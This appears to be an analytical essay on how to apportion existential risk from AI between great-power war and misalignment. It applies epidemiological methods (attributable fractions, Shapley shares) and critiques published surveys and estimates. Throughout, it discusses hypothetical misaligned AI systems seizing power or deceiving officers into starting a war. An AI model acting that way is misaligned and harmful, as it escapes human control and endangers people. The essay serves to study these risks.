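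An analyst who spots this might compare tense futures only with each other and find that war makes a catastrophe 2.5 times as likely, not four times. Putting that adjusted ratio into Levin's formula gives 23.1 percent, which is too low. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* (Erren and Morfeld, 2011) criticizes British estimates of work-related cancers for this mistake. With the adjusted ratio, the second version of the formula gives the right answer, 30 percent.

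Removing the rivalry itself, so that every future was calm, would prevent 48 of the 80 catastrophes. Rivalry's attributable fraction is therefore 60 percent, twice that of war. But if all 1,000 futures were tense, comparing them could not reveal this. Krieger quotes the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose on the same problem: if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies would lead us to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Someone who thinks that every plausible future includes a military rivalry would have to estimate its effect in some other way.

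### Why the fractions can add up to more than 100 percent

In the original invented world, without the tense futures, removing misalignment would prevent all 70 takeovers and leave the 10 catastrophes that people cause themselves, so misalignment's attributable fraction is 87.5 percent. War's is 37.5 percent, and the two add up to 125 percent. The extra 25 percent comes from counting twice the 20 takeovers that needed the war, since either peace or alignment would have prevented them.

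*Why population attributable fractions can sum to more than one* (Rowe, Powell and Flanders, 2004) explains the same thing for diseases. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* (Mason and Tu, 2008) summarizes the explanation by saying that a person with several risk factors may have more than one way to avoid the disease, and so counts toward the fraction for each. Krieger gives the example of workers who developed lung cancer only because they both smoked and breathed asbestos. The extreme case is the intellectual disability caused by phenylketonuria, which requires both a faulty gene and a substance found in ordinary food, and so is 100 percent genetic and 100 percent environmental.

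By the same reasoning, each step that a misaligned takeover requires has an attributable fraction of 100 percent among takeovers. No such takeover would happen if the system had no hidden goals, if testing caught those goals, or if no government gave the system power. The sum of these fractions therefore depends only on how many necessary steps someone chose to list.

Statistical adjustment does not stop risk shares from overlapping. Mason and Tu describe a study by Coughlin and colleagues that linked 79.1 percent of cases of a childhood brain tumour to birth weight and processed meat in the mother's diet taken together. After adjusting each factor for the other, the study still attributed 55.8 percent to birth weight and 52.1 percent to meat. Adjustment keeps the effects of meat out of the share for birth weight, but a tumour that needed both factors still counts toward both shares.

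Risk shares can also add up to too much when the causes do not overlap. Erren and Morfeld imagine two workplace hazards that no worker shares. One doubles the risk of cancer for 20 percent of workers, and the other triples it for 30 percent. Levin's formula gives 16.7 and 37.5 percent, which add up to 54.2 percent, although the two hazards together account for only 44.4 percent. Combining the fractions as if the hazards were independent gives 47.9 percent, which is also too high. Erren and Morfeld conclude that attributable fractions need not add up even without overlap, but they misapply the formula by treating all other workers in each calculation as if they faced no hazard. Measured against the true number of cancers, the fractions are 11.1 and 33.3 percent, which add up to 44.4 percent.

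Researchers who know that shares of risk can overlap can still mislead readers. Krieger recounts how Richard Doll and Richard Peto published a table in 1981 that attributed American cancer deaths to diet (35 percent), tobacco (30 percent) and ten other factors. They knew about the overlap but wrote that they would "ignore the anomaly", hoping that nobody would add up the percentages. Their best estimates happened to total 97 percent, and scientists and journalists read them as parts of one whole. When Peto republished the table in 1985, he gave the total as "200 or more" and explained that the earlier sum was a coincidence. A list of AI risks whose shares total about 100 percent could mislead people in the same way.

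An attributable fraction can also understate a cause's involvement. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, distinguish the proportion of cases that would not have occurred without a cause from the proportion that the cause helped to produce. War may have helped to produce some of the 10 wartime takeovers that peace would not have prevented, like the takeover that war brings forward from 2040 to 2038. It would then have helped to produce more than 37.5 percent of the catastrophes, but no more than the 50 percent in which it was present.

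### Removing the causes one at a time

Making shares add up to the whole requires a way to divide the overlap. The simplest is to remove the causes one at a time and credit each with the further reduction it brings. In the example Mason and Tu report, removing smoking eliminates 41.2 percent of chronic cough, and removing workplace dust as well brings the total to 51.2 percent, so smoking gets 41.2 percent and dust gets 10.0 percent.

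Dust accounted for 21.9 percent when it was the only cause removed. Part of the difference arises because that figure is not adjusted for smoking. Another part is real overlap, which is counted under smoking only because smoking was removed first. In the invented world, the effect of the order can be calculated exactly.

| Order of removal | Credit to war | Credit to misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| War first, then misalignment | 80 − 50 = 30 | 50 − 0 = 50 |
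| Misalignment first, then war | 10 − 0 = 10 | 80 − 10 = 70 |
| Average | 20 | 60 |
| Share of the 80 catastrophes | 25% | 75% |

Each row adds up to 80, but war gets three times as much credit if it is counted first. The last two rows use a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing winnings among the players of a game. It averages a cause's credit over every possible order, so no cause benefits from its position. Eide and Gefeller introduced the method to epidemiology in 1995 under the name *average attributable fraction*.

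With two causes, the method splits the overlap equally. It assigns war the 10 catastrophes that did not involve misalignment, misalignment the 50 takeovers that did not need a war, and each cause half of the 20 that needed both. The four rules compare as follows.

| Rule | War | Misalignment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximate cause | 12.5% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Shapley share | 25% | 75% | 100% |
| Attributable fraction | 37.5% | 87.5% | 125% |
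| Presence | 50% | 87.5% | 137.5% |

The last row counts each cause wherever it appears. If war takes priority, misalignment's share falls to 50 percent. Under the other rules, misalignment gets between 75 and 87.5 percent, while war's share varies fourfold. The same few points of overlap change the smaller source's share proportionally much more than the larger one's.

Ferguson, Alvarez-Iglesias and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating average attributable fractions with confidence intervals*, analyzed the Hordaland data with three causes of cough, which gives six orders to average over. Smoking's average came to 35.0 percent, whether a person lived in a town or the country to 12.7 percent, and dust or gas to 12.5 percent. Together the three explain 60.2 percent. For 25 genetic variants, Ferguson and colleagues estimate that an exact calculation would take a desktop computer more than three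 years, while averaging 1,000 randomly chosen orders took about two minutes.

For AI risk, the main obstacle would be getting the inputs to the calculation, not computing time. It requires an estimate of how much risk remains after removing each possible combination of causes. Two causes have only four combinations, including the one where neither is removed. The 24 risks that Saeri and colleagues put to their experts would have nearly 17 million, and no panel could give a considered answer about more than a few of them.

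Ferguson and colleagues cite a proof that this is the only way of allocating risk that meets several reasonable conditions. In Shapley's version, the shares must add up to the whole, a cause that never makes a difference must get nothing, two causes that make the same difference in every combination must get equal shares, and the shares for two separate problems must add up to the shares for both combined. A critic is likely to reject the equal-shares condition, because it ignores that a misaligned system was trying to seize power while the warring governments were merely careless, and that preventing one costs much more than preventing the other. Someone who thinks these differences matter has no reason to split the overlap equally.

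Krieger considers it a fallacy to make the causes of ill health add up to 100 percent, because when several causes contribute to the same outcome, their contributions must add up to more than that. Krieger argues that the error matters partly because such figures guide spending decisions. Anyone who reads Shapley shares as forecasts of what removing each source would prevent risks the same mistake. War's share corresponds to 20 catastrophes, but ending war prevents 30 if misalignment remains and 10 if it does not.

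Another option is to leave the overlap undivided. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* describes a method based on "causal pies", each of which is a set of conditions that together suffice to cause a disease. The method gives a weight to each type of pie instead of each cause, and the weights add up to 100 percent. Applying the same idea to the invented world gives 62.5 percent to misalignment that did not need a war, 25 percent to war and misalignment together, and 12.5 percent to war alone. Mason and Tu also give interactions their own share. In one of their made-up data sets, one cause gets 14.3 percent of cases, the other 29.1 percent, and their interaction 6.6 percent.

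Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions*, a guide to these methods, notes that researchers disagree about whether fractions from one model may together exceed 100 percent, and that no statistical test can compare the approaches. Every probability in the invented world is already known, so better data would not settle whether war's share there is 25 or 37.5 percent.

### When one cause acts through another

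Removing causes is harder when one of them leads to another. Mason and Tu give the example of smoking during pregnancy, which makes low birth weight more likely, which in turn makes mild intellectual disability more likely. If an analyst removes smoking but keeps the number of underweight babies the same, smoking's share leaves out the harm it does through birth weight. Mason and Tu prefer to remove causes in the order they occur, so that smoking's share includes all its effects and low birth weight's share includes only the effects that smoking did not produce.

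Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell identify two ways that removing one risk factor changes the effect of removing another later. Suppose a population improves its diet and then treats high blood pressure. The better diet prevents some strokes, which the treatment cannot prevent again. It also lowers people's blood pressure, so fewer of them need treatment. The usual calculations, including those in the authors' own earlier software, account for the first effect but ignore the second.

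War-accelerated misalignment is a chain of this kind. Suppose that a list of causes for the invented world includes hurried deployment as a separate cause, that hurry occurs only in wars, and that it explains all 20 of the takeovers that needed the war. Ending war ends the hurry too, so war's attributable fraction is still 37.5 percent. But an analyst who removes war and leaves the hurry at its present level will attribute to war only the 10 catastrophes that people themselves cause, or 12.5 percent. This mistake is easy to make because attributable fractions are defined with all else kept the same, but the analyst should hold fixed only what war does not influence.

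Ferguson and O'Connell's software can also measure how much of a cause's effect follows a particular path. Of war's 37.5 percent, 25 points would come through hurried AI and 12.5 through human fighting. A government could use this split to see how much of war's contribution it could remove by slowing deployment, even if it could not prevent war.

Assigning shares by the order of events does not always give a clear answer. If war is counted first, it gets 37.5 percent and misalignment gets the remaining 62.5 percent. But if the system acquired its goals in training, before the fighting began, misalignment came first and gets 87.5 percent. The initiating cause rule has the same ambiguity.

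### Can anyone remove a cause completely?

Attributable fractions and Shapley shares both assume that a source of risk has been eliminated, but nobody knows how to abolish war or guarantee that no AI system has unintended goals. Mason and Tu quote a similar complaint from Rowe and colleagues, that estimates which eliminate one risk factor and leave the others unchanged "do not represent realistic scenarios". Erren and Morfeld apply this complaint to night work, which some researchers suspect of causing breast cancer. They argue that a society without night shifts would be "utopian", so the number of cancers it would avoid is of little use to anyone planning hospital rotas.

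Complete removal is still a useful comparison because it gives an upper limit on what any effort against one cause alone could achieve, provided the cause has no offsetting benefits. Rigaud and colleagues explain that health researchers often compare the present with a chosen reference level instead of with no exposure. One air pollution study they describe used the World Health Organization's guideline and the lowest level found in the country. If historians judged that the chance of war had never been below 10 percent per century, an estimator could use that as the floor, and war's attributable fraction in the invented world would be 18.75 percent. Using a reference level makes the figure more realistic, but people can disagree about which level to use.

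Ferguson and colleagues note in their 2016 paper that some risk factors are easier to remove than others, so some orders of removal are more plausible. If only one order were possible, they say, the risk should be divided according to that order. Otherwise, an estimator could give more weight to the likelier orders. Someone who thinks researchers are four times as likely to solve alignment before diplomats end war as after would put war's share at 17.5 percent. This is more realistic than equal weights, but it makes the figure depend on the estimator's opinions about politics and technology, while readers will take it for a measure of risk.

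### How the list of causes changes the shares

Shapley shares also depend on how finely an estimator divides the causes. Suppose that war in the invented world requires both a territorial dispute and a breakdown in talks, and the estimator lists these separately. The probabilities are unchanged, and removing either cause prevents the war. But the three causes can now be removed in six orders, and in four of them at least one war cause is removed before misalignment. The two war causes together get 30 catastrophes in those four orders and 10 in the other two, an average of 23.3. War's share therefore rises from 25 to 29.2 percent.

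Splitting the war side further raises its share, to 31.25 percent with three necessary conditions and toward 37.5 percent as the number of conditions grows. The estimator could just as well split misalignment into the four steps that a takeover requires. Misalignment would then go first in four orders out of five, and war's share would fall to 17.5 percent.

Listing a link in the causal chain as a separate heading has the same effect as splitting a cause. If hurried deployment appears beside war and misalignment, war gets 20.8 percent and hurried deployment 8.3 percent, which again total 29.2 percent after rounding. An organization could therefore make its own problem look larger by describing it in more detail. Attributable fractions avoid this defect, since war's stays at 37.5 percent however an estimator divides the other headings, although the sum of all the fractions grows with each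 added heading.

One remedy is to group the causes before calculating their shares. The estimator removes whole groups in every possible order, which gives the war group 25 percent, and then divides that between the dispute and the breakdown in talks. Game theorists call the result the Owen value. With this method, splitting war into two causes doesn't change its total, but somebody still has to decide which causes belong together, and hurried deployment could reasonably go with either war or misalignment.

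### Importance measures in reactor safety

Engineers who assess the risk of nuclear accidents have a similar problem, because the same pump, valve or operator may appear in many accident sequences. They usually calculate several *importance measures* for each component instead of dividing the risk into shares. One of them, Fussell-Vesely importance, is usually defined as the fraction of the risk that would disappear if the component never failed. For war in the invented world, this is 37.5 percent, the same as the attributable fraction. The Fussell-Vesely figures for all the components in a plant can likewise add up to more than 100 percent.

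Another measure, *risk achievement worth*, is how many times higher the risk would be if the component were certain to fail. The risk given war is 20 percent, against 8 percent overall, so war's risk achievement worth is 2.5. This measure and the attributable fraction can move in opposite directions. If the chance of war were 1 percent instead of 20, the total risk would be 5.15 percent and war's attributable fraction would fall to 2.9 percent. Its risk achievement worth would rise to 3.9, because a war would then be a much bigger change from normal conditions. Similarly, a backup pump that almost never fails accounts for little of a plant's present risk, but the plant would be far more dangerous without it.

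## What published estimates count as war and as misalignment

Published estimates of AI risk rarely include a separate figure for catastrophes that need both a war and a misaligned system, so a reader has to work out from the definitions where those cases were counted. The reader has to check what total risk the figures divide, what each category covers, which category the hot-war case falls under, and whether it could fall under two or none.

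The best-known figures come from a 2020 survey of researchers, a 2020 table by Ord, and poppinfresh's 2022 model of great-power war. Some newer work sorts AI catastrophes by source, but nobody appears to have asked a panel since 2020 to divide existential risk from AI into shares that include war.

### The 2020 survey of researchers

Clarke and colleagues sent their August 2020 survey to 135 researchers, most of them at leading AI safety and governance organizations, and 75 (56 percent) replied. Respondents gave probabilities to five scenarios, three of which describe takeovers by misaligned systems. One of the three comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and the other two from Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019).

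| Heading | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | Several AI systems accidentally learn in training to seek influence, and fail catastrophically once they are capable enough |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence |
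| War | AI developments worsen a war between humans, which causes a catastrophe that would not have happened without those developments. The proximate cause is deliberate human action |
| Misuse | Someone intentionally misuses AI, except in a war that would not have occurred without developments in AI |
| Other | Anything else |

The mean answers were 15 to 18 percent for each named scenario and 25 percent for "other". The medians were lower, at 10 to 12.5 percent and 20 percent. The median respondent gave the three takeover scenarios a combined 50 percent.

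Respondents disagreed a lot around these averages. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70 percent or more, while 64 percent of respondents gave 10 percent or less to each of at least three scenarios. Respondents' median confidence in their own answers was 2, on a scale from 0 (chosen at random) to 6 (completely certain).

The hot-war case does not count as war, because the definition requires deliberate human action as the proximate cause and in that case the AI system acts last. It belongs under "Superintelligence" if the system quickly became able to dominate the world, or under part 2 if both armies had fielded systems that went on to seize power. A respondent who thought neither description fit a system given its power by a desperate government would choose "other". The provoked war counts as war because officers chose to fire the missiles, even though a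 misaligned system tricked them into it.

Clarke and colleagues were in effect using the proximate cause rule. In principle, each joint case belongs under one heading, and "other" covers whatever the named scenarios miss, so nothing is counted twice or left out. In practice, the headings don't separate the cases this cleanly, as a coauthor of the survey accepted.

The wording of the exception under misuse creates one overlap with war. Suppose a war breaks out for reasons unrelated to AI, and one side then uses AI to design a weapon that kills everyone. The catastrophe would not have happened without AI, so it fits the war heading. But the war would have happened anyway, so the exception does not apply, and the catastrophe also fits misuse. Clarke and colleagues probably meant to exclude it from misuse, but a respondent following the text could have put it under either heading.

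The "other" category also overlaps with the takeover scenarios. Respondents could describe what they had in mind, and at least a few described variations on the listed takeovers. The 20 percent for "other" therefore includes some misalignment, so the total share respondents attributed to misalignment was probably above 50 percent.

The scenario in Part 1 of *What failure looks like* may include the most joint cases, although its description does not mention war. It requires people to keep handing important work to systems that pursue the wrong goals, and competition, including between states, is an obvious reason they would. If respondents treat military rivalry as a normal part of the scenario, its share would contain many joint cases.

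### How many cases the survey could have misplaced

Based on the mean answers, the published results allow joint cases outside the war heading to make up anywhere from none to about three-quarters of the total. The share would be zero if no respondent imagined a war or a rivalry hurrying a misaligned system into use, and about three-quarters if they all thought every takeover and every "other" catastrophe would come about this way.

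Even if war or rivalry hurried only a tenth of the takeovers, the joint cases would make up about 5 percent of all AI catastrophes. If it hurried a quarter, they would make up 12.5 percent, at least as much as the median answer for war. Anyone who judged war's contribution to AI risk from the war heading alone would then miss at least half of it.

The survey can't show which of these is closer to the truth, because nobody asked respondents about haste. Respondents may not even have applied the definitions. A researcher thinking of the opening example may have put it under the heading "War" without checking the clause about proximate cause. A commenter who tried to draw priorities from the survey thought the takeover scenarios overlapped little with the other two, while Clarke gave overlap as a reason for caution, but neither had figures for it.

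Skipped scenarios add another uncertainty. Clarke explained that the survey asked people not to estimate any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so each average comes from a slightly different group. This is probably why the means add up to more than 100 percent. The war figure excludes anyone who skipped war because it was unfamiliar.

The misplacement might well be smaller than the disagreement among respondents. For "Superintelligence", a quarter of them answered 5 percent or less and another quarter 20 percent or more, so moving 5 points between headings would look small. But averaging partly cancels out disagreement, and it does not cancel out the effect of a definition that puts every wartime takeover under the same heading, because that shifts everyone's answers in one direction.

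The answers show what researchers thought in 2020, years before US Central Command used a language model to rank targets. Opinions were already changing then. Since entering the field, 69 percent of respondents had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario. Quoting the shares as current expert opinion would be a mistake.

### Ord's table and the tenth that belongs to war

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) contains a table of estimates of the chance that various risks cause an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. The table covers all existential risk, so AI is one row among many. Ord says that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low.

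| Row | Chance in the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All existential risk | 1 in 6 |

Natural hazards such as asteroids add almost nothing. The rows add up to about 19 percentage points, or about 18 after subtracting the overlap expected if the risks are independent. That matches Ord's total of 1 in 6, or 16.7 percent, given how roughly he rounds.

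Ord's table has no row for great-power war. He separately guesses that removing such war would cut the total risk by about a tenth, or about 1.7 percentage points. The nuclear war row can account for at most 0.1 of those points. Because the rows add up to the whole total, the other 1.6 must come from rows without war in their names.

Ord does not say which rows they come from, but the table sets a limit for AI. If all 1.6 points came from the "unaligned AI" row, great-power war would be responsible for about 16 percent of that row. If the four largest rows contributed in proportion to their size, it would be responsible for about 8 percent. If war did its damage entirely through engineered pandemics and weapons nobody has foreseen, the figure would be zero. (The upper limit assumes that great-power war doesn't make any of the other risks smaller.)

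As shares of existential risk, these estimates are 60 percent for AI and 10 percent for great-power war. Together they cover between 61 and 70 percent, depending on how much of the war share is already counted in the AI row. Showing them as separate slices of a pie chart, totaling 70 percent, would assume that great-power war never contributes to an AI catastrophe.

These limits take the AI row at face value, and it is unclear what Ord included in it. Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, distinguishes five kinds of AI catastrophe that the row might cover:

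- The system is not trying to do what its operators want.
- It is trying, but makes a catastrophic mistake.
- It obeys its operators, who want something terrible for everyone else.
- It serves the values people think they hold, which turn out to be the wrong ones.
- It has no goals of its own, but its ordinary use makes the world more dangerous, for instance by upsetting nuclear strategy.

Ord writes mostly about the first kind. But Aird quotes Ord's remark that a system's builders may be pursuing "other goals, such as winning wars or maximising profits", and another passage that mentions deliberate misuse as a separate threat. According to Aird, the 1 in 10 could cover all five kinds. It could also cover only some of them, with the rest either negligible in Ord's view or substantial but not estimated.

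The hot-war case fits the first kind, so it belongs in the AI row on any of these readings. The obedient-AI case is harder to classify. It could count as AI risk of the third or fifth kind, or as nuclear war, since the deaths result from a nuclear winter. Under Aird's last possibility, there might be no estimate that covers an obedient system helping a dictator take permanent control of the world, though Ord's "other human-made risks" also include "dystopian scenarios". Depending on how Ord drew the boundaries, this scenario could be counted in two rows, one or none.

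Aird suspects that none of the first four kinds matters more than the other three combined. If that is right and Ord's figure covers only the first kind, the total risk from AI is considerably higher than 1 in 10. War's share of it could then be higher too, because warring states are likely to build weapons that obey them as well as weapons that don't.

### A model of great-power war that is mostly about new weapons

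poppinfresh started from war instead of from a list of risks, and reached an existential risk of 1 to 2 percent before 2100. The obvious route to such a disaster, a nuclear exchange, contributes very little. poppinfresh puts the chance that a large exchange would cause a severe nuclear winter at perhaps 5 percent, and thinks civilization would probably recover from most wars. Two further routes, a victor who imposes its values forever and a second disaster that strikes weakened survivors, each have a probability of about 1 in 10,000 even if a great-power war happens. Over 99 percent of the risk comes from weapons that do not exist yet.

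The calculation for those weapons has two chains, one for a century with a great-power war and one for a century without.

| Step | With a great-power war | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a century | 35% | 65% |
| Somebody invents transformative weapons | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| States deploy them | 30 to 70% | 5 to 30% |
| Deployment causes an existential catastrophe | 0.5 to 25% | 0.1 to 15% |

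poppinfresh describes the total as the risk due to great-power war, but the second chain is about peacetime. Multiplying the midpoints of the ranges, peacetime accounts for about 28 percent of the risk. Geometric midpoints, which suit such wide ranges better, give about 15 percent. The chance of disaster given a war is accordingly somewhat lower than the 3 to 6 percent that the two headline figures imply.

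The counterfactual test reduces war's contribution further, because some catastrophes in the first chain would also have happened in peacetime. Preventing war would remove 57 percent of the total risk using ordinary midpoints, or 77 percent using geometric midpoints. This lowers war's contribution from 1–2 percent to roughly 0.6–1.5 percent.

poppinfresh notes that 1 to 2 percent matches Ord's tenth of 1 in 6. The match is less informative than it looks. Ord's figure is for what a world without great-power war would avoid, including the harm that hostility does to international cooperation. poppinfresh left out that harm, along with the other effects of tension. By poppinfresh's own account the inputs could be wrong by a factor of ten, so a difference between 1.7 and 0.6 percent would be unremarkable, and so would agreement.

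The model lacks a tension pathway, which is directly relevant to the peacetime-rivalry case. poppinfresh argues that tension could raise the risk because rivals cooperate less on other dangers and develop dangerous weapons sooner. Tension could also lower the risk, because states that fear attack may invest in defences that also limit accidents, and states that distrust each other may adopt different policies, so that they don't all make the same mistake. The model includes some catastrophes from weapons deployed in peacetime, but it does not show how many of them rivalry caused.

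poppinfresh calls the proportion due to AI "a key question in this area" but does not answer it, so it is unclear how much of this risk other estimates already count as AI risk. The lists of candidate technologies include AI and autonomous weapons, but also directed-energy weapons, biotechnology, nanotechnology, antimatter and the manipulation of the Earth's own physical processes. The hot-war case would certainly be among the AI risk they count. poppinfresh suggests that a military might knowingly deploy an untested weapon under the stress of combat or for fear of losing, as the government does in the opening example.

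If AI accounted for half of the new-weapons risk, 0.5 to 1 percentage point of poppinfresh's figure would already be counted in any estimate of AI risk that covers military systems. If AI accounted for all of that risk, the overlap would be 1 to 2 points, or 10 to 20 percent of Ord's AI row. So adding poppinfresh's total to Ord's AI row could overstate the combined risk by up to 2 points in a total of about 12. Adding it to Ord's whole table would be a worse error, because the table also covers nearly all the other candidate weapons, if only under unforeseen risks.

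The overlap matters much more for war than for AI. Counting those 2 points under AI instead of war would raise Ord's estimate for AI by at most a fifth, but remove almost all of poppinfresh's estimate for war.

### Language models and one primary cause

The newest figures that divide existential risk from AI by source come from Kauk's November 2026 survey of language models. Each model chose a primary cause and estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similar disempowerment. The median estimate was 10 percent. Rogue AI received 88 percent of the answers about cause, an AI race 10 percent, organizational failures 1 percent, and malicious use almost none.

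Kauk counted the models' votes for the leading cause, not the probabilities they gave each cause, so multiplying 10 percent by 88 percent does not show that they put the risk from rogue AI at 8.8 percent. If every model gave rogue AI a 55 percent chance of being the primary cause and a race 45 percent, the vote would be 100 to 0 for rogue AI. A split of 88 to 10 is therefore consistent with the models giving a race a substantial probability of being the primary cause.

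Kauk used shortened definitions from *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. War has no category of its own, but the AI race category includes "militaries developing autonomous weapons", so it would cover a conventional war that AI weapons escalate to extinction. The hot-war case fits both the AI race and rogue AI categories, but it could count toward only one because each model was limited to one cause.

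The models did not always choose the same cause when asked the same question again. Kauk ran each combination of model and reasoning setting five times, and all five answers matched in 72 percent of the combinations. Kauk also shuffled the order of the causes between runs, which may explain some of the variation.

Kauk compares the models' totals with those of 1,321 human AI researchers who answered the same question, but has no human answers about causes. About 18 percent of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. If the models are partly repeating what people have published, they may favor rogue AI as a cause because people have written more about it than about races.

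### Experts who rated each risk separately

The most detailed recent figures from people come from Saeri and colleagues, who collected them between September and November 2025. None of their 24 risks is war. A state's attack on another with AI weapons would fall under "weapons and cyberattacks" (21.0 percent), which covers harm that requires a person to use AI as a weapon.

The hot-war case fits three rows: "competitive dynamics", "dangerous capabilities", and AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones. Saeri and colleagues report that cost-effective safety measures would lower the chance of a catastrophe from the third by 8 percentage points, to 9 percent, which implies a starting chance of about 17 percent. The taxonomy they used put each documented risk in only its most relevant category, and they list forced labels among their study's limitations.

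The three rows also come from partly different people, because experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about. Of these experts, 68 claimed expertise in competitive dynamics and 125 in AI that pursues its own goals. A specialist in races and a specialist in misalignment could each have counted the hot-war case in full, as the two specialists in the invented world did.

Because the overlap between these three risks is unknown, the chance of at least one catastrophe from them could be anywhere from 21.5 percent, the largest of the three, to about 55 percent, their sum. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the rows. The panel did not estimate the chance that at least one catastrophe happens, and they expect catastrophes to be correlated.

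The same problem affects the estimates of what safety measures could achieve. The panel estimates that cost-effective measures would cut the risk from competitive dynamics by 10 points, to 7 percent, and the risk from dangerous capabilities by 10 points, to 12 percent. Adding the 8-point cut for AI that pursues its own goals gives 28 points. But a minimum testing period that prevented the hot-war catastrophe would lower all three estimates at once, so it could reduce the overall risk of catastrophe by far less than 28 points.

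The low threshold for a catastrophe is another reason these figures cannot be converted into shares of existential risk. Saeri and colleagues report that estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent in forecasting tournaments that defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths instead of one million. A higher threshold could easily change the ranking of risks as well, because competition that causes a financial crash counts as a catastrophe only under the lower one.

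### Newer work that doesn't divide the risk

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about harms on a given scale "directly caused by AI". A forecaster would probably include a takeover by a rushed military AI system, since the system does the damage itself. A war provoked by a misaligned AI is harder to classify, because officers fire the missiles. Forecasters who thought "directly" excluded such a war would omit a catastrophe caused by misalignment from their estimates.

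The panel also gave some forecasts for specific scenarios of AI progress, which the institute used to estimate part of the additional risk from rapid progress. The same design would work well for war. Forecasters could estimate the chance of a misaligned takeover with and without a great-power war, and the difference would be the number missing from the 2020 survey.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists war and misalignment as separate ways the development of very powerful AI could fail, but gives no probabilities for them. Its examples of war are conflicts over AI itself, such as the United States and China going to war because one of them is about to pull far ahead. Its misalignment heading includes a case in which alignment turns out to be easy, "but development is rushed and humanity fails anyway". The hot-war and peacetime-rivalry cases would both go there, whatever the reason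 for the rush. The paper also gives war as an example under a third heading, for states that fail to gain a decisive advantage because their adversaries stop them. Anyone who assigned probabilities to this list would have to decide whether to count such a war under that heading or under war.

*We made a map of the Doom Debate* explains an online tree of the ways AI could lead to disaster, built by a group at the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a research program. Each branch has a probability that a scenario happens and a probability of doom if it does, and users can enter their own. The group describes the branches on each level as both independent and mutually exclusive. Strictly, scenarios with any real chance of happening can't be both, because if two scenarios are mutually exclusive, learning that one has happened rules out the other. War and misalignment are neither independent nor mutually exclusive,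 since a war can lead people to deploy a misaligned system sooner.

Making the branches exclusive prevents double counting as long as every user puts the joint cases in the same place. If one user puts the hot-war case under war and another puts it under loss of control, the tree will show them disagreeing about probabilities when they disagree only about labels. This is a particular risk for a tool that people use to find the sources of their disagreements.

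*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which experts rated how convincing they find various accounts of how AI could become dangerous ("P(doom)" is shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe). These ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total, so an expert can find it entirely convincing both that states will race and that misaligned systems will seize power, and may find each account more convincing because of the other.

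Kempkey and colleagues go furthest towards separating overlapping contributions, though they don't estimate each source's share of the risk. For each route from smaller wars to a loss of control over AI, they ask whether those wars add anything to the risk that great-power conflict already creates. They judge most of their other routes in words such as "likely", which they tie to numerical ranges from British intelligence assessments. These words express how confident they are that a risk rises, but not how much it rises. For example, the judgement that smaller wars very probably make catastrophic terrorism more successful is compatible with those wars accounting for 1 percent of the risk or 30 percent.

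## Using and reporting risk shares when causes overlap

The best way to divide AI risk between war and misalignment depends on what the shares are for. People may want them to set priorities, assign responsibility or describe what a catastrophe would probably look like, and a different rule suits each purpose.

### What the shares are for

A funder setting priorities can use a cause's attributable fraction to calculate how far the risk would fall if that cause were reduced or removed. In the original invented world, where the total risk is 8 percent, war's attributable fraction is 37.5 percent, or 3 percentage points of risk. Halving the chance of war would remove 1.5 points, as long as the remaining wars are no more dangerous than before. A funder who used war's share under the proximate cause rule, 12.5 percent, would expect to remove only 0.5 points. One who used the share of catastrophes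 in which a war was present, 50 percent, would expect to remove 2 points.

Overlap between the fractions is useful for this purpose. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost*, a Canadian study, notes that when a disease has several causes, health services can tailor how they prevent it.

Responsibility is different because it belongs to people and institutions. In the hot-war case, one could blame the government that refused the engineers six more months, the company that trained the system, and the state that started the war. Their shares of the blame need not add up to 100 percent, just as two people who commit a murder together are each fully guilty. Shares must add up only when there is a fixed sum to divide, such as the cost of precautions that several states agree in advance to pay for. Shapley shares suit that negotiation because they add up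 to the whole. A state that meant no harm may object to paying as much as one that did, and the negotiators would then also need something like the intent rule.

Someone who only wants to describe the world needs categories that match the facts they care about. An emergency planner deciding whether food stores and communications must work in wartime needs to know how often a war would be under way when a catastrophe began. In the invented world, this is true of half of all catastrophes, and the planner doesn't need to know whether peace would have prevented them. A statistician who wants to count each catastrophe exactly once would do better with the proximate cause rule.

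| Purpose | Question | Rule that fits | War's share in the invented world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting priorities | How far would the risk fall with less war? | Attributable fraction | 37.5% |
| Dividing a fixed cost | How much should each contributor pay? | Shapley share | 25% |
| Planning for emergencies | How often would a war be under way? | Presence | 50% |
| Listing each catastrophe once | What was the last decisive cause? | Proximate cause | 12.5% |

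### The exchange between Riché and Clarke

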